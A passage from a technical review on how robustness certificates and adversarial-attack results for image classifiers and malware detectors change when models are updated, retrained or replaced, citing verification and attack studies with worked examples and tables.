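This procedure is called branch and bound. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, describe it as a tree whose root is the whole problem and where each split adds two branches. A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs, but an image has too many inputs for this to work well. Only *unstable* ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative within the box, need a split. With 20 of them there may be more than a million cases, so verifiers choose the order of the splits carefully and stop splitting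 a case once it is proved safe. A larger ε widens the ranges and usually makes more units unstable.

A run ends when the verifier proves the property, finds a real counterexample, or runs out of time. A *complete* verifier would always reach one of the first two results if it had unlimited time and exact arithmetic. A timeout is not evidence that the sample is unsafe.

Computers round the numbers they calculate with, so even a finished proof can be wrong. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustance Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were incorrect. The benchmark was designed to expose rounding errors, so 3% is not a typical error rate. The paper also cites a 2025 verification competition in which the same check could give different results on different hardware. Rounding is more likely to invalidate a certificate with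 a margin of 0.00001 than one with a margin of 0.5.

### What remains of a proof after an update

A certificate applies to one set of weights. If an update to the small network lowers the constant from 0.12 to 0.09, the sample's own margin is still positive, at 0.09, but the margin at (0.55, 0.45) falls to −0.01. The new model is therefore vulnerable, even though the proof was correct for the old weights.

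The old proof can still save work. IVAN, a program by Ugare and colleagues, starts on the new network from the cases that settled the old one. Suppose an update changes the margin to $0.12 - 1.1h_1 + 2h_2$. A fresh run would try the whole box, fail, split it and prove two cases, which takes three bounding steps. IVAN could go directly to the two cases and prove margins of at least 0.01 and 0.12. If the update had instead lowered the constant to 0.09, IVAN would have found the counterexample in the first case. This reuse is sound because a ReLU's input is either negative or not, whatever the weights, so the cases always cover the whole box. A poor choice of old cases makes the run slower but can't produce a false proof.

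IVAN also removes splits that did little for the old proof and prioritises those that helped most. In one check on a digit classifier, this cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 76 seconds to under 2. Ugare and colleagues tested two kinds of update: rounding the weights to 16 or 8 bits, and randomly changing every weight by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives the speed relative to a fresh run, so a value below 1 means reuse was slower.

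| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

When the weights changed by 10%, reusing the old splits was slower for four of the five networks because those splits no longer suited the new weights. Ugare and colleagues regard even the 2% change as larger overall than the changes caused by ordinary rounding, pruning or fine-tuning.

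Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, keep the reasons for each old result instead of the splits. For each case without a counterexample, they look for a minimal set of assumptions about the ReLUs that rules one out, then check whether that set still rules one out in the compressed network. When they rounded the weights of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, at least 95% of the sets remained valid in 94% of the old proofs. When they pruned 20% of the connections from small digit classifiers, at least 80% of the sets remained valid in only 47% of the proofs, and 20% or fewer remained valid in 17%.

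The average speed-up was 14.1 times for rounding and 9.2 times for pruning, though three of the pruned cases ran much more slowly than a fresh check. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because Li and Li measured them against a plain solver they wrote themselves. They say that overall performance with that solver may be unsatisfactory, and suggest replacing it with an established verifier.

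For a change to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove how large the update can be before the old cases may stop working. Let $B$ be the smallest lower limit on the margin in any of the cases, and let $\eta$ be the greatest length that the verifier's bounds allow for the feature vector entering the last layer. The old cases still prove safety if the Euclidean length of the weight change is less than

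$$\frac{B}{\sqrt 2\,\eta}.$$

This is Evans and Tanner's limit for the last layer, with bounds for the whole box in place of the values at one input.

If no score differs by more than τ between two models, a sample whose worst-case margin exceeds 2τ on one model is also safe on the other, and no new search is needed. Li and colleagues apply this to a whole dataset. Suppose that, out of 100 samples, 60 have a proved margin above 2τ and another 15 have a worst-case margin of −2τ or lower. The other model is then safe on at least 60 of the samples and at most 85. Li and colleagues don't test the method in their experiments. Using it for updates would also require more than a yes-or-no certificate, because a verifier that stops as soon as its lower bound on the margin is above zero may have proved a margin of only 0.001. It would have to keep running until the bound exceeded 2τ.

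Looking up old results can take longer than it saves. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied this for *templates*, which are ranges of values at a hidden layer that the later layers provably classify correctly. If the ranges for a new check fit inside a template, the verifier can stop there. An existing method with fixed settings ran up to 1.91 times as fast as ordinary verification on some networks, but up to 14% slower on others where few checks fitted. Das and colleagues reduced the average slowdown in such cases from 10.1% to 1.6% by first trying 200 sample checks and switching templates off if too few fitted.

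They ran many checks on one fixed network, so their results apply to updates only by analogy. However, a template remains valid if an update changes only the earlier layers, because it concerns only the later ones. If the later layers change, the verifier has to prove the template again.

None of this helps much with a model retrained from a new random seed. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification as reuse between networks with the same architecture and similar parameters. A pruned network fits that description only loosely, but each remaining unit still corresponds to an old one. A new seed breaks that correspondence, so a split that was useful for the old network has no special value for the new one. The owner has to verify the new model from scratch, and may get a very different answer.

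### Ten seeds and two datasets

Le and Cao measured how much that answer can vary. They trained ten small four-layer ResNets on MNIST and another ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, changing only the random seed within each group. They reduced the Mars photographs to the MNIST format of 28 by 28 grey pixels. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy on the MNIST test set or 84% on the frost test set.

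They then tried to certify the first 100 test images for each network at several values of ε. They used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. They limited each check to five minutes because the number of problems α,β-CROWN solved in the 2025 competition levelled off after that time.

The table gives the average and standard deviation of the certified share over the ten seeds, in percentage points. For the last column, Le and Cao split the images into two halves of 50 and calculated the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves.

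| Dataset | ε | Certified share | Standard deviation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
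| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The standard deviation of the accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the frost images. Stopping at a fixed accuracy would have kept these figures small anyway, so their ratio to the spread in certified shares means little. Still, the experiment shows that networks with almost the same accuracy can have very different certified shares. Part of the difference may come from training length, because some seeds may have needed more epochs to reach the accuracy threshold. Mickisch and colleagues found that the average distance to the decision boundary can fall as training goes on.

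If the 100 MNIST verdicts varied independently from seed to seed, the standard deviation of their total could not exceed 5 points, but at ε = 0.007 it was almost six times that. Some seeds produced networks that were easier to certify on nearly every image. The high correlations fit this, since a network that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other.

On the frost images, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at every ε except the largest, close to what independent verdicts could produce. With ten networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and four of the six frost correlations are below that. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not do as well on new images, but for most of the frost results it isn't clear that any seed was better than the others.

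### What a gap of 83 points implies

Le and Cao also report a gap of 83 points between the best and the worst seed. They don't name the ε, but they quote the gap next to a standard deviation that matches the MNIST result at 0.007. Every network faced the same 100 images. Let $a$ be the number certified for the best network and $b$ the number for the worst, so that $a - b = 83$. At most $b$ of the best network's $a$ images can also have a certificate for the worst, which leaves at least

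$$a - b = 83$$

images that the verifier certified for one network and not for the other. Since $a$ cannot exceed 100, the worst network had at most 17 certificates. An owner who replaced the best network with the worst would lose at least 83 certificates, with hardly any change in accuracy.

This compares the two extremes, but typical differences were also large. The root-mean-square difference between two of the ten networks is $\sqrt 2$ times the standard deviation, or about 41 points at ε = 0.007. Half of these replacements would be improvements, because each loss becomes a gain if the old and new networks are swapped.

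Le and Cao report the totals but not the verdicts on individual images, so the small frost spread doesn't show that the same images stayed certified. Even if two frost networks each had 56 certificates, up to 44 images could have lost theirs in an update while as many others gained one.

### Lost certificates and lost safety

Le and Cao count the images that the verifier certified, but they don't divide the uncertified images into counterexamples and timeouts. Some or even most of the 83 images may therefore have been safe for both networks, so we can't conclude that 83 safe samples became vulnerable.

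There is some reason to suspect timeouts. A seed may produce a network with more unstable ReLUs, which takes longer to verify even if its decision boundary is no closer to the images. The values of ε are also small for MNIST. Ugare and colleagues used a value almost three times as large, 0.02, for a naturally trained digit classifier, and after 16-bit rounding IVAN settled 83 of the checks in about 16 seconds in total. That network had a different architecture, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running a strong attack on every uncertified image would help distinguish the two explanations, because each adversarial example it found would rule out a mere timeout for that image.

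The spread between seeds also depends on ε. Le and Cao deliberately tested a range in which the average certified share went from high to low. Seeds have little room to differ when the share is near 0% or 100%, so the spread is bound to be larger in between. On MNIST, the average share fell by 59 points between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A seed that changed the largest certifiable ε by 0.001, a seventh of the midpoint of 0.007, could therefore change the certified share by about one standard deviation. The "extreme variance" in the paper's title may thus reflect fairly modest variation in the size of the largest box the verifier can certify.

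The boxes for the frost images are too small to describe an attack with ordinary image files, because no other 8-bit image fits inside them. Le and Cao normalised the pixel values and do not state whether ε applies before or after that step. If it applies before, on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest frost box allows a change of 0.0009 × 255 ≈ 0.23 grey levels. If it applies after, the box is even smaller.

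Their definition of robustness also differs slightly from safety, because the prediction must stay the same throughout the box but doesn't have to be correct. This makes almost no difference on MNIST, where accuracy is above 99%. It could matter for the frost networks, which misclassified about 16% of the test images.

All twenty networks were small, and Le and Cao trained them without any method for improving robustness. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective, so it rewards networks that are easy to certify. This might reduce the differences between seeds, but the experiment didn't test that possibility. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest gains reported in these papers ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao argue that many of these gains are unconvincing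 because the spread between seeds in their own experiment was larger. This spread is a good reason to repeat such experiments with several seeds, but it was measured on naturally trained networks and is not an estimate of the spread for certifiably trained ones.

An owner could respond to the variation by training several networks with different seeds and deploying the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test data. Their objection affects what share of new images the owner should expect to certify, but it does not invalidate the existing certificates.

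## Attack experiments on replaced models

When a verifier runs out of time, an attack may still show that the sample is unsafe. Attacks also run on much larger networks than those in the certificate experiments, including networks trained to be robust at ε = 8/255. These networks have many apparently safe samples that could become vulnerable when the model is replaced.

### How an attack searches the box

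The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, write the change as

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that rises as the model does worse on the true class $y$. With the curved margin $0.5 - 100\,\delta_1\delta_2$ from the earlier example and ε = 0.1, the gradient at the sample is zero, so the step goes nowhere, although the margin at the corner (0.1, 0.1) is −0.5.

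*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) starts from a random point of the box and takes many smaller steps of size α:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big[x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big].$$

The projection Π moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest permitted value. In the example, suppose the random start moves the inputs by (0.02, 0.03) and α is 0.025. The gradient is no longer zero, and the next two points are at (0.045, 0.055) and (0.07, 0.08). The margin at the second point is −0.06, so the attack succeeds after two steps.

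PGD can fail if the step size α is poorly chosen. If the steps are too long, the search jumps back and forth over a narrow error region, and if they are too short, it runs out of steps before reaching the region. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoPGD, which sets the step size automatically. It starts with long steps, halves their length when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point found so far.

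The choice of loss can also make an attack fail. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 leaves the decision boundary where it was, but the cat picture with scores of 4.1, 3.6 and 0.2 now has a logit margin of 500. The probability of "dog" is then about $e^{-500}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The computed gradient is also zero, so PGD cannot move, however close the boundary is.

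AutoPGD can instead use the *difference-of-logits ratio*,

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat picture it is −0.5/3.9 ≈ −0.13 before and after the multiplication, so the rescaling no longer hides the boundary.

AutoAttack runs four attacks: AutoPGD with each of the two losses, FAB, and Square Attack. FAB, like DeepFool, looks for the shortest change that crosses the boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients and makes at most 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein point out that two attacks can have nearly the same success rate on a model but succeed on different samples, so AutoAttack counts a sample as vulnerable if any of the four attacks succeeds.

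### When an attack fails

An attack can fail because the box contains no misclassified points, or because the search stopped too early, started in the wrong place or followed a useless gradient. In the last case, which researchers call *gradient masking*, the boundary is still near the sample, but the gradients do not lead to it.

Masking can distort a comparison of two models because it can affect one and not the other. Suppose the two models have identical decision boundaries, but only the old model's scores have the extreme scale of the example above. A cross-entropy attack would fail against the old model on many samples where it would succeed against the new one. The count of robustness negative flips would then be high even though no sample had gone from safe to vulnerable.

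*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) proposes testing an attack on planted cases. Before training, the auditor gives a few training images a wrong label. After training, the auditor keeps the images whose wrong label the model has learned and searches for a permitted change that reverses it. Such a change seems likely to exist for many of these images, since similar images kept their correct labels. Repeated failure to find one would therefore be a reason to suspect the search, but it would not show which ordinary samples are vulnerable despite surviving the attack.

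### Replaying an old attack

A tester can try to avoid a new search by testing the new model on the adversarial example that fooled the old one. If the new model also misclassifies that example, the sample is vulnerable under the new model too. Otherwise, the test shows only that the new model classifies that one point correctly.

For linear classifiers we can calculate what a replay misses. The old model's worst corner is $x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and at this corner the new score is

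$$s'(x) - \varepsilon\, w' \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w).$$

A fresh search lowers the new score by the full $\varepsilon\|w'\|_1$. If no weight is zero, the difference between the two is

$$2\varepsilon \sum_{i:\ \mathrm{sign}(w_i) \neq \mathrm{sign}(w'_i)} |w'_i|.$$

When one linear model replaces another, replaying an old adversarial example can lower the new model's score less than a new attack would. Only the weights whose sign has changed contribute to this difference. For example, the sample at (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.5 under both the old model, $3x_1 + 3x_2 - 2.5$, and the new model, $3x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$. With ε = 0.1, the old adversarial example at (0.4, 0.4) has an old score of −0.1 but a new score of 0.5, so replaying it has no effect on the new model. The sample is still as vulnerable as before, because the new score at (0.4, 0.6) is −0.1.

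Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, produced the same failure with trained models. They first trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Then they altered two central pixels in every image so that the two had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model can't use this clue, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and read off the class. After retraining, gradient attacks still fooled the linear model, and a change to the marked pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither kind of attack transferred. (Tramèr and colleagues describe the second attack as flipping the sign of both pixels. That would leave their product unchanged, so presumably only one flips.)

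Replays are also poorly suited to studying lost safety, because a sample that was safe under the old model has no old adversarial example to replay. One could replay the point where the old margin was lowest, but ordinary transfer experiments start from successful attacks, so they only include samples that were already vulnerable. They can show that a vulnerability survived an update, but not how many new ones appeared.

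### How far apart two models' boundaries are

Transfer is nonetheless common, and Tramèr and colleagues investigated why. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST, and again on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for malware detection. They moved in a straight line from each test sample until one model's prediction changed, then measured how far along the same line a second model's prediction changed. The difference between the two lengths is the distance between the models' boundaries in that direction. They did this towards an adversarial example, the nearest sample of another class, and a random input that the first model put in a different class.

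For most pairs of models and all three kinds of direction, the two models' boundaries were on average closer to each other than to the sample. The exception was when the first model was a support vector machine, whose adversarial directions led to much larger gaps between the boundaries. For one pair of neural networks on MNIST, the first network's boundary was a Euclidean distance of 1.64 from the sample in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues used an attack of length 5, which goes well past both boundaries and so usually transfers.

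These numbers are less reassuring for a sample that is only just safe. The gap of 0.32 is about 20% of 1.64, and if box distances varied by a similar proportion, a boundary at 9/255 could easily move to within 8/255 after an update. The measurement also follows a line chosen for the first model, so it is only an upper limit on the distance to the second model's boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular changes would fool a model. Their method follows from a short argument. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, and suppose that an attack needs only a fraction α of the effect that a full-length step along $g$ would have. If $k$ perpendicular unit vectors each have a component of at least α along the direction of $g$, the squares of these components add up to at least $k\alpha^2$. They cannot add up to more than 1, so

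$$k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

The limit can be reached if there are enough dimensions. For example, α = 0.2 gives 25 such directions. On MNIST, an average of 44 directions per image fooled one fully connected network, and 25 of those also fooled a deeper one. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15 directions fooled the first and 2 of those also fooled the second. The region of errors that two models share can therefore be large or fairly small.

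Some changes lower accuracy even though they are chosen without using any model. Moving every 3 towards the average 7, and every 7 towards the average 3, by a Euclidean length of 4 reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. A version for all ten digits, kept inside an ε-box of 0.3, left accuracies ranging from 2% for the linear model to 66% for the convolutional network. If one of these models replaced another, many samples would remain vulnerable to the same change.

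### Equally good models with different weak points

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which an attack on the old model fails on its replacement, in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. A *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one. Hsu and colleagues computed such sets for small decision trees, listed the permitted changes that fooled the best tree and tried them on the other trees. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on unaltered samples classified more of the attacked samples correctly.

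On any set of attacked inputs, the error rates of two models differ by at most the share of inputs on which their predictions differ, so replacing a model can lower the error rate only if the two models disagree on some of those inputs. If the best tree misclassifies every attacked input and another tree disagrees with it on 30% of them, the other tree's error rate is still at least 70%.

Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping a diverse set of models and switching when an attack appears. This could stop an attacker who has only old adversarial examples. But the main experiment only replays old examples, so it doesn't show that the boxes are safe under the other trees. Hsu and colleagues describe a single sparse model as vulnerable, and an attacker who obtains the replacement can search it for new examples. They also tested attacks on several trees at once, and report that switching could still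 help.

Raina and Gales attacked each model separately, which is the right test for comparing vulnerability. They call a sample *universally attackable* if a change below some threshold alters the prediction of every model in a group. They used ordinary image classifiers with four different architectures. They trained a detector on attacks against three of them, then used it to predict which images would be attackable on the fourth, a wide ResNet.

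They show the universal share only as a curve, but their detector scores imply limits on how much the models differed. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are attackable) with recall (the share of attackable images that get flagged). If a share $p$ of the images belongs to the group sought, flagging everything gives a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, hence

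$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Raina and Gales report each detector's best F1 over all thresholds, which cannot be lower than this. For CIFAR-10 images that were attackable on the wide ResNet but not on all three other models, the lowest of these scores under PGD was 0.245, so $p$ was at most 14%. Replacing any one of the three models with the wide ResNet could therefore have made at most 14% of the images newly attackable. For images attackable only on the wide ResNet, the limit is 0.6%.

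These limits depend on a rather weak search. By the same calculation, at most 53% of all images were attackable on the wide ResNet with changes below 0.03. A good attack on an ordinary network should succeed almost every time at 8/255, which is close to 0.03. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.7% with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. Raina and Gales used eight steps, and may also have measured the changes after rescaling the pixel values. Their results are better evidence of which images are easiest to attack than of which are safe.

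### Seven robust models

Angioni and colleagues measured what happens when one robust model replaces another. They took seven CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench collection, all built to resist changes of up to 8/255. They attacked 2,000 test images separately on each model, using 50 steps of AutoPGD with the difference-of-logits ratio loss. They numbered the models M1 to M7 from highest to lowest robust error and compared every old model with every possible replacement.

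Even when the new model had the lower robust error, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips. The largest rate that Angioni and colleagues list is 6.30%, for replacing M3 with M5. Robust error fell by 0.90 percentage points, from 41.55% to 40.65%, so the share of images that went from vulnerable to apparently safe must have been 6.30 + 0.90 = 7.20%. The attack failed on 1,169 images under M3. Of these, 126 (about 10.8%) became vulnerable under M5, while 144 others became apparently safe, raising the number that withstood the attack to 1,187.

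The table gives the same calculation for the ten replacements with the highest flip rates among the 14 that improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness. Angioni and colleagues used these ten to test a training method meant to reduce the flips. The last column gives the flips as a share of the images that withstood the attack on the old model.

| Replacement | Robust error, old → new | Flips | Improvements | Total changed | Robust samples lost |
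|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 → M5 | 41.55% → 40.65% | 6.30% | 7.20% | 13.50% | 10.8% |
| M4 → M5 | 40.90% → 40.65% | 5.45% | 5.70% | 11.15% | 9.2% |
| M1 → M5 | 44.15% → 40.65% | 5.40% | 8.90% | 14.30% | 9.7% |
| M3 → M4 | 41.55% → 40.90% | 5.35% | 6.00% | 11.35% | 9.2% |
| M2 → M5 | 44.05% → 40.65% | 5.25% | 8.65% | 13.90% | 9.4% |
| M2 → M3 | 44.05% → 41.55% | 5.15% | 7.65% | 12.80% | 9.2% |
| M5 → M7 | 40.65% → 36.70% | 4.95% | 8.90% | 13.85% | 8.3% |
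| M3 → M7 | 41.55% → 36.70% | 4.15% | 9.00% | 13.15% | 7.1% |
| M6 → M7 | 39.45% → 36.70% | 4.00% | 6.75% | 10.75% | 6.6% |
| M1 → M7 | 44.15% → 36.70% | 3.25% | 10.70% | 13.95% | 5.8% |

Flips tend to be rarer when the new model is much more robust. A larger improvement shifts the balance from losses to gains, while the total amount of change stays about the same. M3 → M5 changed the status of 13.50% of the images and M1 → M7 changed 13.95%, although the second replacement produced only about half as many flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found a similar pattern for ordinary errors when language models are updated, such as from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Smaller gains in performance came with more negative flips, and the same shift from losses to gains may explain part of this.

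If vulnerability under M5 were independent of vulnerability under M3, the expected flip rate would be 58.45% × 40.65%, or about 24%. The measured rate is roughly a quarter of that, so the two models mostly fail on the same images.

Nor are the flips just ordinary errors under another name. On 3.34% of all the unaltered test images, M3 was right and M5 was wrong. Even if every one of these had withstood the attack on M3, they would account for only about half of the 6.30%. For the rest, the new model still classified the image itself correctly. (This comparison is approximate. Angioni and colleagues give 2,000 as the number of images for all their measurements, but 3.34% of 2,000 is not a whole number, so the figures for unaltered images probably come from the full test set of 10,000.)

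### How much of the 6.30% is real?

Some of the flips may be false, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples that already existed under the old model.

M7, a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, gives an idea of how often the attack may have missed. The RobustBench leaderboard lists its accuracy under AutoAttack as 59.53%, a robust error of 40.47%. Angioni and colleagues measured a robust error of only 36.70%. Part of this 3.8-point difference could come from their use of 2,000 images, but the typical sampling error for a random selection of that size is about one percentage point. The 50-step attack therefore probably failed on a few per cent of all images that AutoAttack would have broken.

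If the attack also missed 3.8% of the images on each of M3 and M5, at most 3.8 of the 6.30 points could be false, because every false flip is a miss on the old model. Misses on the new model hide true flips, which could add up to 3.8 points. The true rate would then lie between 2.5% and 10.1%. If the attack tends to miss the same images on both models, most of these errors cancel and the true rate is closer to 6.30%.

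Testing the old model on each point that fooled the new model, then starting another search on the old model from that point, can remove some of the false flips with little computation. If either attempt succeeds, the sample was never safe. Running all of AutoAttack on both models would help more, though it would still not prove that the remaining samples had been safe.

When two models are close, it is also uncertain which is more robust. M5 beat M3 by 18 images, the difference between 144 improvements and 126 flips. If each of the 270 changes were equally likely to go either way, a difference at least this large would occur about 30% of the time. The evidence that M5 is more robust than M3 is therefore weak, although the two models clearly protect different images.

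We also can't tell from this experiment what caused the flips. The seven models come from different research groups and differ in architecture and training method. Some also had more data: M7 was trained on additional unlabelled images, and M5 started from a network pretrained on other data. The models are ordered by measured robustness rather than date, so M3 → M5 replaces a model from a 2020 paper with one from 2019. None of these replacements is an update that a model's owner actually made. A company that retrains its own model on slightly newer data might see fewer flips, and one that changes architecture and data together might see about as many as here. Each method has only one trained network, so the flips also include any that a new random seed alone would have caused.

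### What changes when nothing but the training run changes

One could isolate the effect of the seed by training the same robust model twice, changing only the seed, and counting the flips between the two models. The available studies of repeated training measure only related quantities.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured *churn*, the share of unaltered test images that two models classify differently. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 repeatedly with the same method. Accuracy was 93.97% with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points, but the churn between two runs was 5.72%. Much of this churn was on images that the first run had misclassified. Among the images it had classified correctly, churn was 2.62%, or about 2.5% of all test images. The 2.5% is an ordinary negative flip rate, and it is within the range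 of 1.35% to 4.09% that Angioni and colleagues found for their ten replacements. Evidently, changing only the seed can cause about as many ordinary negative flips as changing the model.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues then looked for the sources of churn in a smaller network, a ResNet-32. On a CPU, churn was 7.96% with nothing fixed and 5.74% when every run started from the same weights. Fixing only the order of the training images made almost no difference (7.87%). Fixing both made the runs identical, with zero churn. On a GPU, churn was still 3.7% with both fixed. GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences grow during training until the weights diverge. An owner who retrains on a GPU with the same starting weights and image order may therefore still get a different decision boundary.

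Robust models may vary even more. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) trained three architectures ten times each and compared the runs' predictions on 100,000 artificial images that resembled the training data. The runs disagreed more after adversarial training than after standard training. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy, and less accurate models can disagree on more images. Lei and colleagues didn't search any boxes, so their measure does not include new errors in a box whose centre is still classified correctly.

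Crawford and colleagues addressed the question more directly. They attacked a network and then tested the successful adversarial examples on four copies trained from different seeds. For each example, they measured how much the copies' average output changed between the original and altered images, and divided this change by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies also responded roughly as they would to an image of the wrong class. A value near 0 means that the attack exploited a weakness of one training run. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.1.

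| Attack limit ε | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At 8/255, replaying attacks on a new copy of the standard network would work well, but for the adversarially trained network it would miss many vulnerabilities. The adversarially trained network classified 87.8% of the images correctly when they were unaltered and 61.6% under attack, so about 26% were classified correctly only when unaltered. If 36.6% of these had an adversarial example specific to the training run, such images would make up nearly 10% of the test set.

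This is not a flip rate, because a fresh search of a copy might find a different adversarial example in the same box, and the image would then be vulnerable under both networks. But the copies presumably have weaknesses of their own, and some of these may affect images that were safe under the first network. The result makes it plausible that a new seed alone causes a good part of the turnover between robust models. It also suggests that turnover is more likely when ε is just large enough to fool a network on some images than when it is large enough to fool it on nearly all, since attacks that depend on the run are common in the first case and rare in the second. In the second case, hardly any images are safe to begin with, so few can become vulnerable.

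### Since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the count of robustness negative flips with a stronger attack or with several seeds of one robust model. Later work on flips has mostly concerned unaltered samples. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), for example, studies updates that add new classes. It attributes many flips to shrinking margins, since a slight shift of the boundary can then change even a confident prediction, and it tries to preserve the margins of the old classes. A small worst-case margin should make a safe sample fragile in the same way, but the method was not designed to protect every point in a box.

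Models have since become more robust. M7, the most robust of the seven, ranked 36th on the RobustBench leaderboard by April 2026, and the best published models now classify more than 70% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. With more apparently safe samples, more could become vulnerable in an update. It is unknown whether the newer models also agree more closely on which samples appear safe.

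## Malware detectors retrained over time

Owners of malware detectors have to replace their models regularly because malware keeps changing. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise the code until no scanner flags it. A trained detector therefore gets worse over time, an effect called *concept drift*. *REPLICANT* (2026) points out that this drift is partly evasion, since developers change their malware to avoid detection.

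*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared malware detectors that were never retrained, retrained periodically, or retrained only when a statistical test detected drift. Across 400 experiments, detectors retrained after detected drift were much more accurate than those never retrained, and only slightly less accurate than those retrained periodically.

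### Replaying updates on dated samples

To study updates, researchers take programs with known dates, train a detector on the oldest ones and update it with each later batch. They reconstruct the updates from the programs' real dates rather than taking them from logs of deployed products.

*Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019), written for the security company FireEye, describes how retraining a malware detector can introduce new errors. It used a public collection of 1.1 million Windows programs. The old model was trained on programs first seen between January and August 2017. The new model was also trained on the programs from September and October that the old model had misclassified. Accuracy on programs from November and December rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new model misclassified 246 test files (0.12%) that the old one had classified correctly.

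Records of real scanners provide little evidence about learned decision boundaries. Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes*, collected 2,185 malware samples and submitted them daily to up to 46 antivirus engines over 135 days. One engine failed to detect 537 of the samples at least once after detecting them the day before, while a few engines had no such failures. These engines matched files against signatures, and the failures may have occurred because vendors deleted a signature that caused false alarms or merged several into a more general rule.

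In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues tracked the verdicts of 65 engines on 14,423 files for over a year. Engine updates were the main reason verdicts changed, and more than half of the changes reversed the next day. The true status of these files was unknown, so some changes may have been corrections. The finding also affects the reconstructions, because most of their labels come from the same kind of engine.

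### Flips of unmodified malware

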